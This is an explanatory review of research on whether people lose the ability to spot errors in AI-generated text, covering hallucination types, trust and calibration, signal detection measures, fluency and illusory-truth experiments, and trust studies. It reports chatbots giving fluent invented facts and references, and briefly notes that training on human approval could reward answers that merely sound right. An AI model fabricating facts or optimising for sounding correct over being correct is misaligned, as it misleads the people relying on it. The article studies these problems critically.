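# Can people lose the ability to detect errors in AI-generated text? Evidence on overtrust, calibration and fluency

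## What losing the ability to detect errors would mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text that reads smoothly whether or not it is correct. People use that text for medical questions, court filings, computer code and scientific papers, and a human reader is often the last check before someone acts on it. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers have begun to ask whether regular use of AI makes people worse at error detection, which means noticing that a text contains a mistake. The question needs care because readers can miss more errors for several reasons other than lost skill.

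In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three had the wrong title and the wrong year (he finished in 2001). None of the systems searched the web, which many chatbots now do. Still, each answer was a believable title for a machine-learning thesis, in good English, with a university and a date. A reader who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong, but readers usually see only one answer and would find no sign of the error in its text.

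### Which errors a reader can see

Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations and classify them in many ways. *HAD* (2025), a project that trains models to find these errors, distinguishes wrongly recalled facts, fabricated entities, contradictions within the output and omitted information. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, adds breaks in logic. These categories matter less to readers than whether they can detect the error from the text alone.

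*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) used separate labels for errors that readers can spot in the text and claims they would have to look up. Crowd workers marked the faults in 1,300 paragraphs of news text, some written by journalists and some by the language models of the time. From the paragraph alone, workers could mark a self-contradiction, an absurdity, or a bad currency conversion (£1,000 given as $18,868). They labelled claims they could not judge "Needs Google". They used this label most often on the human-written paragraphs, so the need to look things up seems to come with specific, informative prose, whoever wrote it.

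| Kind of error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The wrong year for a dissertation | An outside source, or knowledge the reader already has |
| Invented source | A court case that does not exist | Looking the source up |
| Faulty inference | "The patients took the drug and recovered, so the drug works" | Careful reading, if the premises are on the page |
| Contradiction | A company will lay off many employees but has no plans to cut employee hours | Reading alone |
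| Omission | A contract summary without the penalty clause | Comparison with the original |

These classes overlap a little. A specialist catches many false facts without looking them up, and most people will miss a contradiction between two sentences forty pages apart.

In real use, errors that readers can spot from the text alone appear to be a small minority. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 exchanges between users and chatbots and found errors in 251. Of those, 157 conflicted with facts about the world, 85 with what the user had supplied, and only 9 with the surrounding context. The conversations date from 2025 or earlier, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to current systems.

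Invented references are perhaps the clearest example of an error that people cannot catch just by reading. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewed a system's answers to scholarly questions. The system often got the journal name, an author or the article's identifier wrong in otherwise real references. The experts rarely noticed, and one who did had found a mistake in their own name. The system also interpreted "BVI" in "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", and based an explanation on that mistake. The explanation was internally consistent, so a non-expert who checked it for contradictions would have accepted it.

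In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), about two thirds of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, and more than half of that group said they recognized them by poor content quality. But people can only report the errors they noticed, so the figure leaves out any that were written well enough to escape notice. One participant acknowledged this limit: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

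### Trust, reliance and confidence

Trust and reliance overlap in ordinary speech, but studies measure them differently. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve one's goals, and overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. People may rely on a tool they don't fully trust because it saves time or reduces their workload. The paper mentions lawyers who filed a court brief containing six non-existent cases from a language model. This was overreliance, but the brief alone doesn't show whether the lawyers trusted the tool or were just in a hurry.

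Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgment on one occasion, from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the machine's judgment for one's own. Either can occur without the other, and either can lead to loss of skill. So the number of wrong answers people accept in a single session is not evidence that anyone has lost skill.

Calibration and discrimination are just as easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely people's confidence in a system matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how much more confident they are in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If a system is right 80% of the time, a user who gives every answer an 80% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated. But she has no discrimination, so her confidence can't help her find errors. A second user gives each right answer a 60% chance and each wrong one 20%. He is badly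 calibrated, because the answers he rates at 60% are always right and those he rates at 20% are always wrong, but his ratings separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

The Brier score, a common summary measure, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The first user scores 0.16 and the second about 0.14. The badly calibrated user does better because the score combines accuracy and calibration. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) therefore recommends reporting the two separately alongside it. Because they are distinct, an intervention can bring users' average confidence into line with a system's accuracy without helping them catch any more mistakes.

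Two older terms come from research on cockpits and control rooms. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Experts show it too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites earlier research in which training and instructions did not prevent it. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well for a while. Both terms describe how people behave with the machine present, and neither covers what the same people could do without it.

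### Separating sharpness from suspicion

If a reader caught 80% of faulty texts last year and catches 60% this year, the reader may have become worse at telling faulty texts from sound ones or less willing to flag texts in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, separates these possibilities by also measuring the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound texts that the reader wrongly flags.

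In the simplest version of the theory each text gives the reader some feeling that something is off. The feeling is stronger on average for faulty texts, but it varies, so the two ranges overlap. The reader flags a text when the feeling passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

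d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%. A higher c means that the reader needs more suspicion before flagging a text. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same model for a memory test to calculate the hit rate as Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate as Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the inverse of z. Since c is subtracted in both formulas, raising it lowers both rates.

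Last year's reader, with 80% hits and 20% false alarms, had a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a criterion of zero. What the fall to 60% means depends on the other column:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| This year, false alarms down | 60% | about 8% | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| This year, false alarms unchanged | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| This year, false alarms up | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

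If false alarms fall to about 8%, the reader separates good texts from bad as well as before and has only become more reluctant to object. If they stay at 20%, sensitivity has dropped by about a third. The criterion also moves in this case, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, which shifts as they draw closer. If false alarms rise to 40%, the reader is close to guessing, and the whole fall in hits comes from lower sensitivity. A study that reports only the 60% hit rate cannot distinguish between these cases.

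Reviewers can catch far more or fewer errors just by changing their threshold for flagging one, even if their ability to tell errors from sound work stays the same. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, reviewers with a fixed sensitivity (d′) of about 1.65 catch 50% of errors when they tolerate false alarms on 5% of sound work, and 79% when they tolerate 20%. Gan and Gan also insist on recording false alarms because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect.

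The formulas assume that the feeling varies equally for faulty and sound texts, and where it does not, researchers need a different index. The measure is also noisy. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases gives a d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. For one reader tested twice, a fall from 1.68 to 1.10 is therefore close to the smallest change the comparison could detect, so most studies have to pool many readers. A lower d′ also does not always mean a lost skill, because readers who skim take in less evidence, which lowers their sensitivity.

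### Spotting errors and spotting machines

Researchers also use the same statistics to study whether people can tell that a machine wrote a text. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), for instance, computes d′ and c for people who pick out the AI's answer from a pair. Such results are easy to mistake for evidence about whether people can detect errors.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by humans or AI. Four readers who did not use language models for writing recognised 57% of the AI articles but also mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, a d′ of roughly 0.1, yet they were confident in their judgements. On the same articles, five readers who often used the models for writing recognised 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled around 4% of the human ones, a d′ above 3.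 Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of those five misclassified one.

The group had only five people, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first top performer. Other results are much weaker. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people scored 50–52%, and others in which training raised accuracy to only about 55%. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites earlier work in which more exposure to mixed human and AI content did not help.

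Even the impressive result has little bearing on error detection. The frequent users relied largely on words that AI often uses, such as "testament" and "crucial", formulaic structure and a lack of originality, none of which shows whether a paragraph is true. Heavy use of AI may well teach people to recognise its style while their habit of checking facts gets worse.

### Five reasons why readers might miss more errors

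A rising count of missed errors in scientific papers does not prove that people have become worse at detecting them. A Columbia University team found that 1 in 435 science and engineering papers from the first quarter of 2026 had a reference to a study that could not be found online, up from 1 in 1,600 in 2023, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports a steeper rise in medicine and the life sciences, from 1 in 2,828 to 1 in 277. Authors, reviewers and editors missed all of those references. But the team could count only published references, and nobody knows how many invented ones people caught before publication or how many more drafts now contain them. If authors used AI more, the published numbers would still rise even if readers were as good at detecting errors as before.

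When readers miss more errors, there are at least five possible explanations. Two are that they are making less effort or that they want stronger grounds before they object. For example, someone who has found forty answers correct reads the next one quickly, which can be a sensible use of time. In either case the ability to detect errors is intact, and a warning or a reward for accuracy should make readers catch more errors again almost at once.

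People also tend to miss more errors as their attention tires over long stretches of checking, even when they are trying to find them. Rest should reverse this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task and lists deficits in attention, motivation and training as separate obstacles to noticing a cue.

Skill decay means that a person who could once find the errors unaided no longer can, for lack of practice, even when rested and motivated. Gan and Gan summarise research on skill retention, which finds that unused skills fade and that cognitive and accuracy-based skills fade faster than physical ones. Checking a text is highly cognitive, so it is reasonable to suspect that this skill could fade too. The closest real-world observation comes from colonoscopy, where unaided detection fell after clinics introduced AI, though the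 study was observational and cannot separate loss of skill from changes in effort or case mix.

Some readers never learned to detect errors, so they cannot have lost the ability. A student who has always had a chatbot check her sources will do badly on an unaided test, and to an employer she may look like a colleague whose skill has faded. But her scores before and after a year of AI use would be the same, and she needs to be taught the skill for the first time, whereas the colleague needs a refresher.

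Finally, errors may have become harder to detect even if readers' ability hasn't declined. In 2021, Dou and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors of common sense and coherence, the kinds any reader can see. Less obvious errors can remain. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 false entries in AI answers about European heart guidelines. Of these, 42% had a wrong numerical threshold, 24% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10% had a fabricated attribution. An automated checker had flagged these entries first, so the count excludes any errors it missed. Still, a slightly wrong threshold is surely harder to notice than an invented drug. Rarer errors are also harder to catch, because people tend to miss a larger share of things they seldom encounter.

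Strictly, only skill decay is a loss of ability. A patient who gets the wrong dose is harmed whatever the reason the reviewer missed the error, but the remedy depends on that reason. Refresher training won't help a reviewer who knows how to check but has stopped bothering. That reviewer may respond to a bonus for accuracy, which wouldn't help someone who no longer knows how to check.

### What would show a loss

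To show that the ability to detect errors has decayed, a study has to rule out other explanations. It needs new items, because participants can get familiar ones right from memory rather than skill. Participants have to work without the AI, since otherwise the test measures how well the person and the AI perform together. A delay between the last AI session and the test lets fatigue and short-lived habits wear off. A comparison group that did not use AI over the same period shows what would have happened without it. When natural errors are too rare for a test, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in material that experts have otherwise verified.

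Showing decay in particular also seems to require an unaided baseline test of comparable difficulty, to establish that participants had the skill at the start, and some reason for them to try hard at the end.

Trattner, a media researcher at the University of Bergen, has turned much of this into a protocol, with two measures, for tools that help people check claims. The first measure, the Epistemic Transfer Effect, is how earlier AI use affects people's later judgment without it. One group practises checking claims with AI while another spends the time differently. Both groups later judge new claims without AI, and the effect is the difference in their performance.

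The meaning of a negative effect depends heavily on what the comparison group did. If that group practised without AI, the effect means that the AI group would have done better with ordinary practice, though its members may still have improved. A negative effect is more worrying when the comparison group did an unrelated activity, because AI practice then left people worse off than no practice. Neither comparison alone shows that anyone fell below their own starting level.

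Trattner's second measure, the Tool-Removal Cost, is the difference between performance with and without the tool immediately after practice, when the tool is randomly assigned. It measures only how much the tool helps at that moment. Someone who scores 20 points higher with the tool may be better, worse or no different without it than before. A large difference is therefore not evidence of dependence or lost skill, although knowing it would help an employer plan for an outage.

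A hypothetical example from Trattner shows how two different descriptions of the same result can both be correct. Suppose that people tested later without AI are 70% accurate if they practiced with it, 70% if they practiced without it and 60% if they didn't practice, and that having the tool available adds 20 points. Compared with unaided practice, AI practice made no difference to unaided accuracy, and the extra 20 points disappear when the tool is removed. Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan". Compared with no practice, AI practice raised accuracy by 10 points, which people keep without the tool.

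Even Trattner's own data fall short of the protocol. In a collaborative experiment, 552 American adults practised on ten health claims, either with one of two AI interfaces or with sources alone. In a test straight afterwards, users of one interface scored 88.6% with the AI and 69.2% without it, while users of the other scored 92.1% and 64.3%. Because everyone did the assisted claims first, practice or fatigue may account for part of these large apparent Tool-Removal Costs.

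After a median of eight days, 474 participants returned and judged sixteen new claims without AI. The data neither established a difference between the two interfaces nor showed that they were equivalent within five percentage points. The experiment could not have detected an absolute loss of skill, because it had no group without practice and the earlier and later tests used different claims of unknown relative difficulty. Eight days is also short compared with the months or years over which professional skills might fade. The assistant gave only correct judgments, so participants never had a chance to catch it making an error.

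## Psychology experiments on fluency, coherence and belief

Decades before chatbots, psychologists found that people take the ease of reading a statement as a sign that it is true. They call this ease processing fluency, and clear print, common words and familiar ideas all increase it. This is one possible explanation for why readers might miss errors in smoothly written AI text. However, most of the experiments measured belief in single sentences, and only some involved looking for mistakes.

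### How ease becomes a judgement of truth

The usual explanation is that readers notice when a sentence is easy to read but don't know what made it easy. They attribute the ease to the content, so the claim seems familiar, and because familiar claims are usually true, they treat that as evidence for it. They also search their memory less for reasons to doubt the claim, because nothing feels wrong. Either effect may lead them to accept a false claim.

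Schwarz et al. (2020) distinguish perceptual fluency, which depends on things like how long a word stays on the screen, from the ease of working out what a text means. A chatbot's advantage is presumably of the second kind, since its sentences are orderly and its wording is predictable, but its print is no clearer than anyone else's.

The psychologists Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig use the term "fluency heuristic" for a much narrower idea, a rule for choosing between two options that a person recognises: pick the one that comes to mind faster. Someone asked whether Milan or Modena has more inhabitants might choose Milan because they recognise the name more quickly. The task doesn't involve reading prose or catching false statements, so evidence about this rule is of little use for understanding error detection.

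Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether ease of reading affects judgments of truth by changing only the colour of the print. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Blue and red letters stood out against the white background, while green, yellow and light blue letters were harder to read. The students judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance and the less visible ones true at chance level.

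The difference was small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.13. Cohen's d, which is different from d′, is the gap between the averages of two conditions divided by the spread of scores. Other experiments on colour contrast have produced values from about 0.1 to more than 1.5, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

Colour was unrelated to whether the statements about geography were true. A reader who relies on it accepts more true statements and more false ones. This is a change in criterion (how readily the reader accepts a statement as true) and does not necessarily mean lower sensitivity (how well the reader tells true statements from false ones). Most fluency experiments report average truth ratings, which alone cannot distinguish a change in criterion from a change in sensitivity.

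### Repetition and belief

Repetition is the most studied source of fluency. In a typical experiment, people read a list of trivia statements. Later they see the same statements mixed with new ones and judge whether each is true. A claim such as "The ice cream cone was invented in the USA in 1924" tends to seem truer the second time, whether or not it is true. Researchers call this the illusory truth effect.

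*The truth about the truth*, a meta-analysis by Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), describes two ways to measure how repetition affects belief. Researchers can track how much a statement's truth rating rises between its first and second appearance, or they can compare repeated statements with new ones in the same test. The meta-analysis found an effect size (d) of about 0.4 for the first measure and about 0.5 for the second. If ratings follow a normal curve, a d of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen repeated statement would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

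*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants in total. Most of the experiments tested a narrow case, repeating trivia word for word within one session to convenience samples at Western universities. People who read a chatbot's answers see longer passages, usually want to use them for something, and seldom see the same sentence twice.

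A higher truth rating also doesn't necessarily mean that someone believes a statement enough to act on it. A person can change their rating from "probably false" to "unsure" without being ready to repeat the statement to a patient or put it in a contract.

### When readers know better

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition can make people more likely to believe false claims even when they know the truth. Researchers had long assumed that repetition works only on claims whose truth people don't know, and the study tested this by checking what each participant knew. One of the false statements was "A sari is the name of the short plaid skirt worn by Scots". According to Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods*, reading it once made participants more likely to believe it later, even if they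 could correctly name the skirt when asked. The effect appeared on a six-point scale and again when 40 other students at Duke University answered true or false.

Fazio and colleagues called this knowledge neglect, meaning that people have the relevant fact in memory but fail to use it. To explain it, they compared two models of how people judge a statement. In the knowledge-first model, people search memory and rely on fluency only if the search fails. In the fluency-first model, they can judge a statement true because it is easy to process, before searching memory at all.

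The models have three probabilities: K is the chance of retrieving the relevant knowledge, F is the chance of saying "true" because the statement feels easy, and G is the chance of guessing "true" when neither knowledge nor ease determines the answer. The table uses invented values to show how often a person would accept a falsehood if repetition raised F from 0.1 to 0.3, with K = 0.9 and G = 0.5.

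| Model | Chance of calling the falsehood "true" | New statement | Repeated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G] | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Fluency first | F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G | 14.5% | 33.5% |

Repetition would barely affect a well-informed reader who relied on knowledge first, but would more than double that reader's error rate if fluency came first. The original data fitted the fluency-first model better.

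*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that result. In the original knowledge-first model, different combinations of F and G gave identical predictions, so no data could determine their values. The model also assumed that people use their knowledge equally well on true and false statements. That is doubtful, because a false statement is less likely to remind readers of the fact that refutes it, and readers who do remember the fact must still notice the mismatch. After both problems were fixed, neither model fit the older data clearly better. Two new experiments with 324 people, designed to distinguish the models, then favoured the knowledge-first model.

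How strongly people know a claim to be false matters most. The new experiments relied partly on very implausible statements, and the models' predictions for these differ widely. Repetition may slightly increase belief even in such statements. In another experiment, people who had read claims such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" five times rated them somewhat truer than new ones, though still below the midpoint of the scale. About half the participants showed no effect or the opposite one. Knowledge probably protects readers better against absurdities than against errors like the one about the sari, which put a plausible term in the wrong place. Errors in AI text are more often of this second kind.

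In experiments with young adults, those who judged whether each claim was true when they first read it used their knowledge in the later test, and repetition no longer made the claims seem truer. Someone who reads an AI answer for its gist doesn't get this protection. Checking the answer at the time may help even if the same claim turns up again weeks later.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this Moses illusion in 1981. The task is closer to error detection than the trivia experiments are, because the question contains a mistake that readers know enough to catch.

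A common explanation is that people check the words of a question against memory only until the match is close enough. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with a story about water. If the question names Nixon instead, people notice. Whether readers catch a mistake therefore depends on how close it is to the truth as well as on what they know. The wrong drug thresholds that experts found in AI answers about heart guidelines are similarly close to the correct ones, and a cardiologist who knew the right number could still miss them.

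In 2008 Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz asked people the Moses question in print that was either easy or hard to read. When the print was hard to read, more people noticed the mistake, but fewer correctly answered a question that had no mistake in it. The hard print seems to have made people less willing to trust the first answer that came to mind.

Later experiments did not support the bolder claim that hard-to-read type makes people reason better in general. Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues reported in 2007 that students solved more trick problems, which have a tempting wrong answer, when the print was poor. One such problem is to find the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the original experiment with sixteen attempts to repeat it. They found that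 hard-to-read fonts slowed people slightly but had no effect on the share of problems solved.

That failure weakens one step of the explanation, the idea that reading with effort automatically leads to careful thought. It doesn't affect the separate finding that people rate statements as truer when they are easy to process. It also means that hard-to-read fonts are a poor remedy for overtrust in chatbots.

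### Coherence and the search for contradictions

A text can also seem true because its parts fit together. According to *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018), people evaluate a claim by asking whether it agrees with other things they know, whether it is internally consistent and plausible, what evidence supports it, whether others accept it and whether its source is credible. They can examine each of these in detail or rely on how easy the claim is to process. Coherence is a reason to believe a text, and it also makes the text more fluent because each sentence prepares the reader for the next.

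Coherence is a fairly good reason to believe an account when its parts come from independent sources. Two witnesses who agree are more convincing than one. But the sentences in a chatbot's answer are not independent, because the model writes each one to fit those before it. An early mistake can shape everything that follows, as it did when the system misread "BVI" and built a consistent explanation on that error.

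Readers often fail to notice when a text contradicts itself. In the 1970s Ellen Markman gave children short contradictory essays. In one, there was no light at the bottom of the ocean, but fish there recognised their food by its colour. Many of the children found nothing wrong. Adults do better, but not reliably. In 1982 Arthur Glenberg and colleagues found that adults who were searching for contradictions still missed many, yet believed they had understood the text.

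*Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, a doctoral dissertation by Flores Cruz (2026), used the same method with passages written by AI. Some inconsistencies were internal, which in this field usually means that two parts of the text conflict, and others were external, which usually means that the text conflicts with what the reader already knows. In one experiment, readers were told that a human had written the passage, that an AI had written it, or nothing about its author. The supposed author had no significant effect on hit rate, sensitivity or criterion. In an exploratory analysis, reading comprehension and working memory predicted how well people detected errors.

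Flores Cruz then varied the speed at which words appeared among 100, 300 and 600 words a minute. Most adults read about 200 to 300 words a minute. People at the slowest speed had a higher hit rate and a lower criterion than those at the fastest. Speed had no significant effect on sensitivity.

The dissertation interprets this as evidence that slower presentation improves detection. Hits did increase, but the change in criterion makes the benefit less clear. If sensitivity stays at a d′ of 1, a reader who catches 69% of faulty passages instead of 50% would also wrongly flag 31% of sound passages instead of 16%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A hospital might well accept nearly twice as many false alarms, while an office that checks thousands of routine letters probably would not. The study found no effect of speed on sensitivity, but it could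 have missed a small one.

### Why fluency is often a useful cue

Relying on fluency can be sensible. People mostly tell each other things they believe, and a fact can be misstated in countless ways. A person is therefore likely to encounter the true version more often than any particular false one, so recognising a claim is some evidence that it is true. People also respond faster to true statements than to false ones, which suggests that true statements tend to be easier to process.

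Good prose also used to be evidence, though imperfect, of a writer's competence, and readers could notice it without extra effort. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare it to a costly signal in economics, which is trustworthy because it is hard to fake. Someone who could write a clear, professional paragraph about pharmacology had usually spent years in education or paid an editor.

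Suppose half of all texts are accurate, and 80% of accurate texts are polished but only 40% of inaccurate ones are. A polished text then has a 67% chance of being accurate. If a machine polished every text, that chance would fall to 50%, because accurate and inaccurate texts would be equally polished. A reader who trusted polished texts as much as before would now trust them too much, so a change in the texts alone can make a reader poorly calibrated. Training models on human approval could make the problem worse if people approve of answers that merely sound right.

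Experiments by Christian Unkelbach in 2007 suggest that people learn to associate ease of reading with truth and can learn the reverse. He showed people easily judged statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them after each answer whether they were right. The true statements were always in faint colours, which are harder to read, and the false ones in strong colours. When people later judged obscure claims without feedback, they took the faint ones as more likely to be true.

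Chatbot users have a harder lesson to learn than Unkelbach's participants, who got immediate feedback on every answer. A user may never find out that an answer was wrong. The participants also had a new rule to adopt, whereas a user has to learn that how smoothly an answer reads is unrelated to whether it is correct.

There is another reason to doubt that uniformly smooth text will seem uniformly true. Wänke and Hansen (2015) emphasise that people react to ease mainly when it stands out against other material or against their expectations. The repetition effect is also larger when people judge a mixture of old and new claims than when all the claims are old. If everything a person reads is equally polished, the polish may stop making any one claim more convincing. Readers would then have lost a cue that once helped them find errors, but they would not necessarily have become more inclined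 to believe what they read.

### What happens with machine-written text

This problem appeared earlier in machine translation. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Older systems often produced garbled sentences, so readers had a sign that the translation might be wrong. The neural systems that replaced them wrote more fluently but sometimes produced clear sentences unrelated to the original.

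Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how translation errors affected trust. They showed 89 people five translated news passages, supposedly from one system. Everyone saw the same three good translations first. The fourth was good for some people, fluent but wrong for others, and clumsy but closer in meaning for the rest. The fifth was good again. Participants rated their trust before and after seeing a human translation of each passage, so those given the wrong translation could discover the error.

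Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation and recovered with the next good one. After the fluent but wrong translation, it fell by only 0.21, a change not significantly different from the control group's. Trust in the wrong translation itself rose only from 3.00 to 3.11 once the human version appeared.

It was a pilot study, and the result has several possible explanations. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether people had understood the human translation, so some may never have realised that the meaning differed. Nobody lost money by trusting the wrong version. The study used only one example of each kind of error, and the clumsy passage was so bad that half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it. At the start, 57% of the group that saw the misleading translation viewed machine translation positively, against 31% of the group that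 saw the clumsy one. Still, a reader who does not know the source language cannot compare the two texts, as a professional translator can, and so can judge only the fluency.

Zhang and colleagues studied this question with language models, recruiting 81 people online who claimed no expertise in the topics. Each participant read three short academic summaries, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated their truth from 0 to 10. Some summaries contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China and a molecule called "Theanine-B", but were written in the same scholarly style as the accurate ones. When the summaries had no label or other signal, participants rated the false ones 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .43), so there was no sign that readers could tell them apart.

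Differences in subject weaken that comparison. Among the unlabelled texts, the false summaries were about silk and matcha, and the only true one was about quantum computing, which readers may have scored lower because it is a harder subject. Each person also rated only one unlabelled text, so nobody could compare a true one with a false one. Because all the summaries were fluent, the experiment cannot show that fluency caused the failure. Clumsy prose about the Hua Dynasty might have fooled people just as well, since they would have needed to know some Chinese history to realise that the dynasty never existed. Two participants mentioned the writing, and one of them judged accuracy partly by how the text "flowed", but these comments are only suggestive.

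Other participants saw the summaries with a banner saying that AI had generated them, or with a panel showing how many claims had been verified. With the banner, ratings averaged 5.04 for false text and 6.70 for true text. With the panel, the averages were much further apart, at 3.93 and 8.08. Here too the topics differed, and the researchers had set the panel by hand so that it was always right. When they tested the automatic score meant to drive such a panel on 200 AI answers, it distinguished correct from incorrect ones barely better than chance. People who saw the panel were following a reliable signal rather than finding errors themselves. Such a signal would be useful if someone could build one.

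Polish can raise trust even among experts. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to judge research abstracts. The readers rated human-written abstracts edited by a model as the clearest and most trustworthy. They gave the lowest ratings to abstracts written entirely by the model, which was small by current standards, so readers do not automatically trust machine prose. The abstracts contained no planted errors, and an edited abstract may deserve more trust if the editing made it clearer. Longer answers also tend to raise people's confidence, even when the extra words add nothing.

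People can still tell true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles on news judgements, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin (d = 1.12), more than twice the size of the usual repetition effect. They were also better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, so their mistakes leaned towards suspicion. However, false news stories that attract fact-checkers are often sensational, which gives readers a cue that they don't get from a wrong date in a calm paragraph.

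### Could repetition make detection worse over time?

The experiments support the prediction that repeating a claim makes that claim seem truer. This repetition effect does not imply that heavy users of AI will gradually become worse at finding errors in new claims on other subjects.

The illusory truth effect should therefore matter most for errors that recur. If chatbots often repeat the same misconception, or if people copy it from them into articles and emails, readers will meet it repeatedly. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising, but by less each time, with the largest increase at the second encounter, so much of the damage would come early. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2011) cite earlier experiments in which people more readily accepted claims on familiar topics,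 and others in which the effect did not appear in fields where participants said they knew little. Users may thus be most vulnerable in areas where they know enough for a false claim to sound right.

Repetition doesn't explain why readers would accept invented references they have never seen before, or overlook a contradiction or faulty inference in a text they are reading for the first time. But a familiar falsehood could still go unnoticed as a premise and make the argument's conclusion easier to accept.

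A person's susceptibility to the effect on one occasion is a poor guide to their susceptibility on another, so it is hard to establish whether some people are at greater risk over months of use. A long-term study could instead ask regular chatbot users and a comparison group to judge two sets of false claims without AI, one that chatbots commonly repeat and one that is new. If the regular users did worse only on the familiar claims, repetition would be a plausible cause. If they did worse on both sets, there would have to be another explanation, perhaps lower effort, misplaced trust or a real decline in skill.

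## Single-session experiments on trust in AI answers

Experiments on trust in language models usually take an hour or two at most. Participants see a series of answers, some of them wrong, and researchers record whether participants accept each answer and how confident they are in it. Because these experiments test people only once, they measure trust at one moment and not how trust or skill changes.

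### How well confidence tracks accuracy

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. Each participant read 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some groups got multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of language models that runs from high-school to professional level. Others got trivia questions with answers of a word or two. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations, and in the second, 179 people saw explanations with altered wording and length. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which newer systems have replaced.

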